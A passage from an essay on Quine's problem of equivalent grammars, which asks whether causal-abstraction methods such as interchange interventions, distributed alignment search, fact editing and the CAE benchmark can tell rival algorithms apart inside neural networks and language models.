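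This result does not decisively answer Quine, because right-first can still pass if its variable may be in the first layer. Swapping the copies of b and c there produces another ordinary input, and Network 2 gives the correct output for the same reason as Network 1. The definition of constructive abstraction allows this because the algorithm may leave out the second layer. Both algorithms are therefore abstractions of Network 2, and they differ only in how they treat its second layer.

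Even the result for the second layer is fragile. Suppose we add a third unit that copies b and has no connection to the output unit. The network computes its answers exactly as before, and if we swap whole units, right-first still predicts only half the cases correctly. But the layer now contains all the information in the input again, because a is the exclusive-or of the first unit and the new one. A map can re-describe the layer as a, b xor c, and b. If we swap the second of these values and translate back, the network gives the answer that right-first predicts in all 64 cases.

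| Where the inner variable may sit | Left-first | Right-first |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, the copies | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Network 2, the copies | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Network 2, second layer, any map | up to 64 of 64 | at most 32 of 64 |
| The same layer with an unused copy of b, whole units | 64 of 64 | 32 of 64 |
| The same layer with an unused copy of b, free map | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

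So the test can distinguish the two groupings at a layer where the network has merged two of the bits and kept no other trace of them, but not at a layer where the bits are still separate. If the network has merged two bits but also kept a copy of one, the result depends on which maps we allow.

A researcher could refuse to count layers that only copy the input, because every algorithm of this kind passes the test at those layers. That rule seems right for toy networks, and it matches the intuition that Network 2 groups from the left and Network 1 has no grouping. In a trained network, though, copying and computing usually happen side by side. A transformer passes its record of each word from layer to layer and adds to it, so it is much more like Network 2 with the unused copy than without it.

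### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

An experiment on arithmetic closely resembles the three-bit test. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, given as "X+Y+Z=", until it made no mistakes. They then asked which two numbers the model adds first.

Suppose the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 5 + 6 + 1. If the model adds X and Y first, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should change the answer from 14 to 11 + 8 = 19. The same swap should give 4 + 7 = 11 if the model adds Y and Z first, and 6 + 2 = 8 if it adds X and Z first. Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for each partial sum in each of the model's twelve layers, allowing each sum up to 256 rotated dimensions.

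Up to the fourth layer, X, Y and Z could be located separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11 it had added all three, and only the total remained. Between these layers, the algorithm that adds X and Y first had a higher IIA than the algorithms for the other two orders. But it was still only partly accurate, as was every other algorithm except the trivial one, which adds all three numbers in one step and so specifies no order.

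The advantage of X + Y probably comes from the order in which GPT-2 reads. As Pîslar and colleagues point out, it has access to X but not yet to Z when it processes Y. The result is therefore some evidence about what the model does, but it may reflect the order of the numbers more than a rule the model has learned. The same doubt would arise for a sentence, because a listener who hears A, then B, then C may well do something with AB before C arrives, even if his grammar groups B with C.

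Partial scores are also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that succeeds on 70 percent of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. To address this, they let different algorithms describe different inputs. They compared each pair of inputs, found a large set on which one algorithm's swaps succeeded often enough, assigned those inputs to it, and repeated this with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs that no other algorithm could handle to the trivial one. When the required accuracy was high, these combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms did.

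They did the same for a logic task in which the model had to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One procedure works outwards from the inner parts. The other uses De Morgan's laws to push the outer "not" inside, which turns this example into "X or not Y". The two procedures always agree, so they are equivalent in Quine's sense. A combination that included a value from the first procedure covered 75 percent of the 64 possible inputs with perfect accuracy, and one that included a value from the De Morgan procedure covered 88 percent. The single algorithms covered about half or less.

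This is weak evidence for the De Morgan procedure, because the difference is only eight inputs, the search chose inputs because the swaps worked on them, and the experiment did not test the two procedures against each other. But a mixture is plausible for "ABC" too, since a speaker might group A with B in some sentences and B with C in others.

### Davies's conditions for networks

Evans's criterion required one inner cause behind each group of related abilities, and in 1990 Martin Davies worked out what this would mean for a neural network. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) sets out Davies's three conditions and argues that language models can meet a version of them.

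Davies first requires a semantic description, in which the network's inputs and outputs represent something. Words do, so a language model meets this condition. His main condition is causal systematicity. If several input-output pairs follow a common pattern, a single component of the network must help to produce all of them. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". The same component should help to produce both answers, and a different one should be involved when the question is about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies calls the last condition syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar. It requires inputs that follow the same pattern to share some physical property, and that property must be what activates the common component.

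Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" has one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no exact property in common, nothing guarantees that they trigger the same process.

Budding replies that this asks too much. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have embeddings close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

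Budding may be conceding more than she has to. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a word's embedding as generic at first, with later layers adjusting it to the context. The word "coffee" therefore starts with the same numbers in both phrases, apart from any adjustment for its position, and this seems to be the shared property Davies wanted. Budding's looser condition matters more for paraphrases that use different words. But closeness alone is weak evidence of tacit knowledge in those cases, because a network that had memorised every sentence separately could still store similar sentences near one another. The case for tacit knowledge therefore rests on causal systematicity.

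### Moving the Eiffel Tower

As evidence of causal systematicity, Budding cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in a language model. They disturbed the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to particular components in the middle layers. They then changed the weights of one such component so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in a different city.

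After an edit that changed the tower's location in the model to Berlin, the model also answered differently worded questions as if the tower were there, and even mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way. Unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, editing one should have left the others unchanged. Budding concludes that the edited component is something like a common cause, and that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

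She acknowledges that some edits failed to spread and that some affected facts they should not have. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits at the place the first step had picked out. So a successful edit shows that changing a component can change the answers, but not that the model had stored the fact there. Budding's thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), develops the argument further, setting criteria for such interventions and judging two methods by them. She finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of the methods identifies tacit knowledge.

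Budding also presents causal systematicity as an answer to Quine. Even when two systems behave alike, intervening on a common cause in one changes a whole family of outputs, while intervening on a memorised pair in the other changes only that pair. This is true, and Evans used essentially the same test to tell a structured theory from a list, but it doesn't yet distinguish two structured systems from each other.

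If we fix the copy of b at 1 in either three-bit network, the network gives the wrong answer on all four inputs where b is 0 and the right answer on the other four. In each network, a single unit is a common cause of every answer that depends on b. This is evidence that both networks are systematic and that neither has memorised anything, but it doesn't distinguish the network that groups from the left from the one that doesn't group at all.

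Distinguishing between rival rules about facts would need a more targeted experiment. Suppose one model works out a landmark's country from its city, while another stores the city and country as separate facts. Before any editing, they give the same answers. If we move the Eiffel Tower to Berlin by changing only the city, the first model should place it in Germany and the second should still place it in France. Rewording the question about the city would not reveal this difference. The remark about the Brandenburg Gate is more promising because it goes beyond the edited fact, but it is only one example and was not designed to distinguish between two such arrangements.

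Budding's own example of rival rules is easier to settle than Quine's. A network that separates cats from dogs might use the shape of their ears or the shape of their pupils, and she says a picture of a dog with slitted pupils would help to show which. New cases can't help choose between extensionally equivalent grammars, because the grammars agree on all of them.

### Letting linguistics choose the maps

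Much of the trouble in the three-bit example came from having too many possible maps. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using linguistics to narrow the choice. They would allow only maps that pick out parts of a network consistent with known linguistic rules, treat each rule as a hypothesis about the network's internal causes, and test it by switching the corresponding feature on or off. They would also measure how complicated it is to locate the feature.

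They illustrate the idea with sounds in Turkish. An "n" before a "g" takes on the sound at the end of "sing", because the tongue is already moving into place for the "g". Before a "d" it stays an ordinary "n". If a model has a feature for this rule, switching the feature off should give "senge" with an ordinary "n", and switching it on in the wrong place should give "sende" with the "n" of "sing". Neither form should occur in normal Turkish, so getting them by switching the feature would be good evidence that it implements the rule.

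This improves on trying every possible map. A map that has to follow a rule about neighbouring sounds can't be an arbitrary table like the one for the memorising network, and the prediction about "senge" could easily fail. But this is a position paper, and it argues for a way of working more than for any particular result.

The proposal would assume the grammar it is supposed to test if a researcher took the permitted maps from one grammar and used them to judge a rival. For example, a linguist who believed in left-first grouping might allow only maps that give a and b a shared place, which would rule out right-first grouping from the start. It is fairer to let each grammar supply its own maps. This isn't circular, because a grammar can still fail under its own maps, as right-first does in the second layer of Network 2. In Network 1, however, both grammars would pass, so the linguistic restrictions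 would not decide between them.

The difficulty returns in another of the Turkish examples, where "kitap" plus "da" and "kitap" plus "ta" both come out as "kitapta" ("in the book"). One grammar could store the ending as "da" and change the "d" to a "t" after a "p", while another could store "ta" as a second form of the ending. Salhan and Voudouris predict that switching the relevant feature on or off here would change "nothing" in the output, so a researcher would have to look for a change in an inner variable, and which variable depends on the grammar he has in mind.

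A restriction could avoid favoring either grammar if it came only from what the two share, which is all that Johnson would count as real structure. For instance, both analyses of "kitapta" divide the word into a stem and an ending, so a map might have to keep those two apart. Such a restriction would be useful against the theorem of Sutter and colleagues because it would exclude most of the maps that make every algorithm pass. It would help much less with Quine's question, which is about where the two grammars differ.

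### Rival trees for the same sentences

No published study appears to have run a causal test of two extensionally equivalent grammars on the same language model, though the literature is large and growing quickly. The closest experiment on natural language compares two ways of drawing syntax trees by reading a model's activations without changing them.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) uses two systems for marking which word in a sentence depends on which. Both cover exactly the same sentences. Universal Dependencies (UD) links the words that carry most of the meaning, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more weight to small grammatical words. In "The guard has chased the visitor from the room", the main word under UD is "chased", and "room" depends directly on it. Under SUD the main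 word is "has", and "room" depends on "from", which depends on "chased".

The experiment covered thirteen languages and two models, BERT and the older ELMo. Kulmizev and colleagues trained a linear probe to transform each word's activations so that the distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in the tree. A second probe estimated how far down the tree each word was. They used the two estimates to build a tree for each sentence and counted how many words it attached to the right partner.

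On average, both models fitted UD better. In BERT the difference appeared from the third layer, reached three percentage points in the seventh, and was four points when the probe could use all the layers at once. For Italian and Japanese it was more than ten points in some layers. The difference was reversed in several layers for Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent for Finnish.

They checked two simpler explanations for the gap. The amount of training data made little difference, because the gap was almost the same when every language was limited to as many sentences as Turkish, which had the fewest. SUD trees were also not harder to learn in general. A program trained specifically to produce the trees attached 89.9 percent of words correctly for UD and 89.6 percent for SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant.

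The preference for UD may still reflect the probe more than the models. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.91 steps from top to bottom against 4.20 for UD, and the preference was stronger in languages where the tree shapes differed more. Flatter trees may be easier to fit with a probe that works with distances. The SUD trees were also converted automatically from the UD ones, so a model that holds enough information to recover the full UD analysis also holds enough for SUD. The probe measures which analysis is easier to read off with a linear map, and the network may never use what the probe reads, as with the unused copy of b in the three-bit example.

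Causal studies of syntax generally test one analysis at a time. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs with their subjects. They conclude from this and similar work that language models can become sensitive to the hierarchical structure of sentences. That rules out the crude alternative that a model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" because "cabinet" is the nearest noun. But "keys" is the subject in all serious grammars, so this evidence, like the click experiments, shows that there is some grouping but doesn't favor any one of those grammars.

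More recently, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) applied distributed alignment search to syntactic islands, which are parts of a sentence that block certain questions about what is inside them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applied it across languages. Both train interventions on closely matched sentence pairs, at each position in each layer, and measure how much a swap raises the odds of the word that the other sentence calls for. These are good tests of whether a model uses a certain grammatical distinction. They would test Quine's question if researchers ran them for the inner variables of two equivalent grammars, with equally flexible maps, in layers where the model has begun to combine the words.

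The best opportunity may be a difference in how many constructions one rule covers. In the question "What did the guard check?", the word "what" comes at the front but belongs after "check". Something similar happens in "the pass that the guard checked". One grammar could cover both with a single rule, while an equivalent grammar could have a separate rule for each. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) looked for common mechanisms behind such constructions in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. It reports shared structure, which the single-rule grammar would lead us to expect and which is close to Evans's idea of one state that explains many abilities.

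Boguraev and colleagues did not set out to compare two equivalent grammars, and a supporter of separate rules could say that both rules use the same stored information about the word at the front. To answer this objection, a researcher would have to show that the constructions also share the step that uses this information. One way might be to damage that step for questions and test whether the model also gets worse at handling relative clauses.

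## Stricter tests on systems whose workings are known

Interchange interventions are meant to show which internal states cause a network's behaviour, but they can also create new causes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping part of a layer can change a network's answer through a route the network does not normally use. Researchers have since built stricter tests and tried them on systems whose workings they already know.

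### A dormant route

The effect needs only two hidden units. One unit, *u*, changes with the input but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The other, *d*, has a connection to the output but stays at 0 on every input, so they call it dormant. In their example, a third unit, *c*, seems to do all the work by copying the input *x*:

u = x, d = 0, c = x, and the output is y = 2d + c

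The network outputs whatever number it receives. Let the base be 1 and the source 5. Swapping *u* has no effect because no later unit reads it, and swapping *d* has none because it is 0 on both inputs. Swapping both together also does nothing. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees describes the two units by their sum and their difference (apart from a change of scale), and we can then swap the sum and keep the difference:

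| | u + d | u − d | u | d | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the sum from the source | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as if the network had stored its input in the sum. The information about the source came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2, on the sentences about Mary and John at the shop. The model tracks whether the repeated name, "John", came first or second. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running record for each word. Earlier work had traced this position information to attention in layers 7 and 8 and found no significant contribution from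 the feed-forward part.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8 and another in the running record after that layer. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name, on average, after the swap.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
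|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running record | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running record | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward direction seems to carry the position, but most of its effect disappears when the component of it that can't affect later computation is removed. Swapping the whole feed-forward part even makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

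Many such routes are possible in feed-forward layers. This layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

Dormant routes may also explain why researchers could change where a model places the Eiffel Tower by editing parts of the model that did not seem to store its location. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction, so it can work by opening a dormant route. This weakens Budding's case for tacit knowledge, because an edit that affects many sentences about the tower may have created a common cause for them instead of revealing one that already existed.

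### Whether the route is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called these results "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the label. In terms of the sum and the difference, the output of the small network is

y = (u + d) − (u − d) + c = x − x + x

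On this description, the network has three copies of its input, two of which normally cancel. Swapping either the sum or *c* gives the source's answer, and the arithmetic gives no reason to treat *c* as the real copy. Wu and colleagues call this a case of multiple abstraction.

Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels in their small example depend on the choice of axes, but they argue that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as the feed-forward part and the running record. They also find it implausible that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain copies that exactly cancel.

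Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected component can make a good explanation look bad. If we do this to the direction of *c* and swap from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full change. The change is this small because the direction was shortened and not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues use such directions at full length, which gives an output of 5. The same is true of the sum, so the check does not distinguish them in this network, where only one direction in the layer affects the output and a full swap along it always gives the source's answer. The check can be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer passes on 768 numbers.

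The two groups agree on the figures for GPT-2 but not on their importance. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4 percent of answers a failure to find anything, because it is far below the model's 91.6 percent accuracy on the task. They add that the share of the preference removed can be a misleading measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 percent and a swap lowers this to 50.25 percent, the swap removes half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three like this one could together change it.

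The directions for facts about landmarks changed whole answers much more often, but Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each one on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a perfect score on such a test supports only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer".

Evans required the state behind an ability to be active whenever the speaker uses the ability. Swapping a whole component tests this better than swapping a direction chosen for its effect, because the component then has a value that some input actually produces. By that check, GPT-2 does not get which name came first from the feed-forward part of layer 8, even if we label the direction found there as representing it.

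### Ten systems with agreed explanations

Nobody has a complete, agreed account of how GPT-2 completes these sentences, which makes such disputes hard to settle. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, collected ten simulated systems that do have agreed explanations. For each one they wrote a detailed model, a simpler causal model and a map between the two. They then spoiled the match by changing the system, the explanation or the map:

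| System | Detailed model | Agreed explanation | One way they spoiled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles | Ideal gas law | Wrong power of temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times as fast |
| Heat along a line | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat does not spread |
| Heat on a surface | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too easily |
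| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Rigid grid of spins | Neighbours interact twice as strongly |
| Compiled transformer | Network activations | Program that ranks numbers | Reversed ranking |
| Genes in a fly embryo | Gene levels in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Wrong cells |
| Adding circuit | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | "Or" in place of exclusive-or |
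| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | "Or" in place of exclusive-or |
| MOS 6502 microprocessor | Transistors as switches | Logic gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

The compiled transformer is a neural network whose weights come from a program and not from training, so its algorithm is known exactly.

Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty measures on these systems. Some compare only outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changes in the input, some examine what information the inner states carry, and the rest intervene on the inner states. They wanted a measure to give valid explanations an error of at most 0.10 and invalid ones an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures based on causal abstraction were the best at separating valid explanations from invalid ones, and they worked on every system. Many of the others applied only to some systems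 or gave valid explanations large errors.

Their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), turns the equation for constructive abstraction into a score. With *L* for the system and *H* for the explanation,

CAE = average over interventions *i* of D(Run(*H* after ω(*i*)), τ(Run(*L* after *i*)))

As before, τ translates the system's state into the explanation's terms, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the explanation. D measures how far apart the two results are, for example as their squared difference. The error is 0 if the results always agree. One version of CAE starts from an intervention on the explanation and finds a matching one on the system, and the other does the reverse. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare inner variables as well as outputs, and its interventions can set a variable to a value that no input produces.

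CAE also tests faithfulness. An explanation that omits part of a system implies that this part makes no difference, so the test sets the omitted parts to random values and leaves the explanation unchanged. If the system's translated result changes, the error rises.

### Six broken explanations

Méloux and colleagues also built six small cases in which a false explanation agrees with the system on ordinary inputs. They ran each measure 100 times on each case and checked whether the scores for the valid and false explanations differed significantly.

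| What is wrong | IIA | CAE without the faithfulness test | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A food supply that the explanation omits also affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two omitted variables can switch on the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An inner value is the input times three, not two, and a later step corrects for this | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation gives an inner variable an effect on the output that it doesn't have | Caught | Caught | Caught |
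| The explanation is wrong about an inner value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation denies an inner variable's real effect on the output | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Two of the IIA results are puzzling. In its usual form, IIA only copies values from real runs, so it should miss a mistake about a value that no input produces. It should catch an explanation that denies a real effect, because swapping the inner variable would change the system's output but not the explanation's. The benchmark reports the opposite in both cases, so its version of IIA must work differently. Each version catches only two of the six, and neither checks the inner values or the omitted parts.

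The case with two omitted variables shows what the faithfulness test adds. According to the explanation, the input sets *m* and *m* sets the output *y*, where each is 0 or 1. This is true of the sound system. In the broken one, two further variables, *p* and *q*, leak into the output:

y = m or (p xor q)

In normal use *p* and *q* are both 0, so *y* always equals *m*. Swapping *m* between runs can't reveal the leak, because *p* and *q* are still 0. But if *m* is 0 and we set *p* to 1, leaving *q* at 0, the output becomes 1 while the explanation predicts 0. Setting both *p* and *q* to 1 doesn't reveal the leak, since their exclusive-or is 0 again, and no test with *m* at 1 reveals it either. If each test sets all three variables at random, it has a one in four chance of exposing the leak, and the chance that ten tests all miss it is less than 6 percent.

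It is debatable whether the leak makes the explanation false. The system behaves exactly as the explanation predicts on every ordinary input, and the leak is as dormant as the unit *d* was. Makelov and colleagues would leave a dormant route out of an account of how a network normally works. Under the faithfulness test, the omission is an error because the explanation implies that *p* and *q* could never matter. This stricter standard makes sense if an explanation should also cover what happens after damage, as Evans's evidence from lost abilities requires.

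About 30 interventions were usually enough to tell a false explanation from a valid one. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisy. Méloux and colleagues also compiled transformers that rank lists of two to fifteen numbers, and tested an explanation that goes wrong only when the first number is the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. The number needed to find a mistake thus depends on how rare the mistake is, not on the size of the network. If a mistake affects one case in a thousand, about 3,000 random tests give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

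The evidence for the faithfulness test is narrower than the size of the benchmark suggests. In at least eight of the ten systems, the explanation leaves out nothing the test could disturb, so the main support comes from the leak and the omitted food supply. Méloux and colleagues also designed the measure, the systems and the failures.

They admit that CAE has a more basic limit. It measures an explanation's error under a given map, but it doesn't stop someone from making the map complicated enough to pass. They require each variable to have its own separate group of parts, but this excludes free maps only if the parts must be actual neurons, and that restriction would also exclude useful rotations. If a researcher may re-describe the activations first, someone building a free map can extend its table to cover changes in the unused values too, at least when there are finitely many of those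 values.

### Two explanations that both pass

Rejecting false explanations is different from choosing between two valid ones. In the hand-built exclusive-or network, the not-both formula matches the neurons a, b and n in the first hidden layer and leaves out the second, while the either-alone formula matches r and s in the second and leaves out the first.

If the faithfulness test disturbs every neuron that a formula leaves out, both formulas fail. On the input (0, 0), setting either r or a to 1 changes the network's answer. But under that rule, no explanation could skip a step. Méloux and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the researcher mark skipped steps as internal, which exempts them from the test. They do this for the inner wires of both electronic circuits. With the same exemption, each formula has an error of exactly 0, even for combinations of intermediate values that no input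 produces, so neither rule gives a reason to prefer one formula to the other.

The same happens with the three-bit network that only copies its inputs, where both groupings have an error of 0. CAE can reject a rival only when the rival is false of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its values at each layer match the network's activations there. By the second standard, the longer description that covers both hidden layers is the best account of the exclusive-or network, and each formula is only part of it.

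This is a sensible way to settle that case, but a complete record of the activations would match even better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be short enough to give understanding. Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and the two formulas could tie again because they are about equally long.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses a score called congruity to test whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. The researcher makes altered copies of each network by changing only parts that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own altered copy than those of the other network. Activations count as alike if a linear map can turn one set into the other with little error.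 If the two networks run the same algorithm, each should be closer to the other network as often as to its own copy, and congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own copy, congruity is 0.

The main test resembles Quine's example, but with six schools instead of two. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sort the list first, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. The experiment used a hundred networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

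Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for completing a sentence with a name, and the Pythia models share another. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and this remains unexplained.

A test like this might show that two Danish boys had learned from different textbooks, but not which textbook either boy had used. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow either the factored or the expanded procedure for the three-pair task. Comparing another network with both kinds could help identify its procedure, much as a researcher might compare a native speaker of English with boys from both schools. But the network might resemble one kind more closely and still follow neither procedure.

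Congruity also depends on earlier decisions. Researchers have to identify which parts of each network don't matter before altering them. They also have to choose a level of detail and which maps to permit, since these choices determine what counts as the same algorithm. With no limit on the maps, almost any two networks that solve the task would count as running the same algorithm.

### Finding variables without a hypothesis

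The benchmark's measures all need a candidate explanation. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the explanation's variables from measurements of the system, including some made during interventions. They assume that the system's many parts influence one another only through a few hidden factors, and that each factor has anchors, meaning at least one part that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from it.

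They prove that, given the pattern of influences among the parts, only one arrangement of factors meets the anchor condition, apart from the order in which we list them. The factors' values are less constrained. Any relabelling of a factor's values preserves the system's behaviour, even under interventions, as long as later steps use the new labels. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the only relabellings left are changes of scale and zero point, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

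In simulations where the true factors were known and at least some of the relationships were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In a sample of these settings, the averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but randomly mixing the learned factors lowered them only to between 0.58 and 0.65. When all the relationships were non-linear, the ordinary correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79. The method clearly recovers something about the true factors, but much less precisely than the theorem would allow.

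We can apply the anchor condition by hand to the three-bit networks because we know their connections. In the network that only copies a, b and c before computing the answer, the smallest arrangement has one factor, which takes in all three bits, so there is no grouping. In the network whose second layer computes a xor b, one factor takes in a and b, another passes on c, and a third combines the results. No factor combines b with c, so the arrangement favours left-first grouping, even though no one proposed that grouping beforehand.

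Adding the unused copy of b removes the guarantee. The unit for b now feeds both the exclusive-or and the copy. As a result, two arrangements with the same number of factors fit the connections. One still has a factor that combines a with b, while the other gives a, b and c separate factors and combines all three in a single step. Neither meets the anchor condition, so the theorem gives no basis for preferring one over the other.
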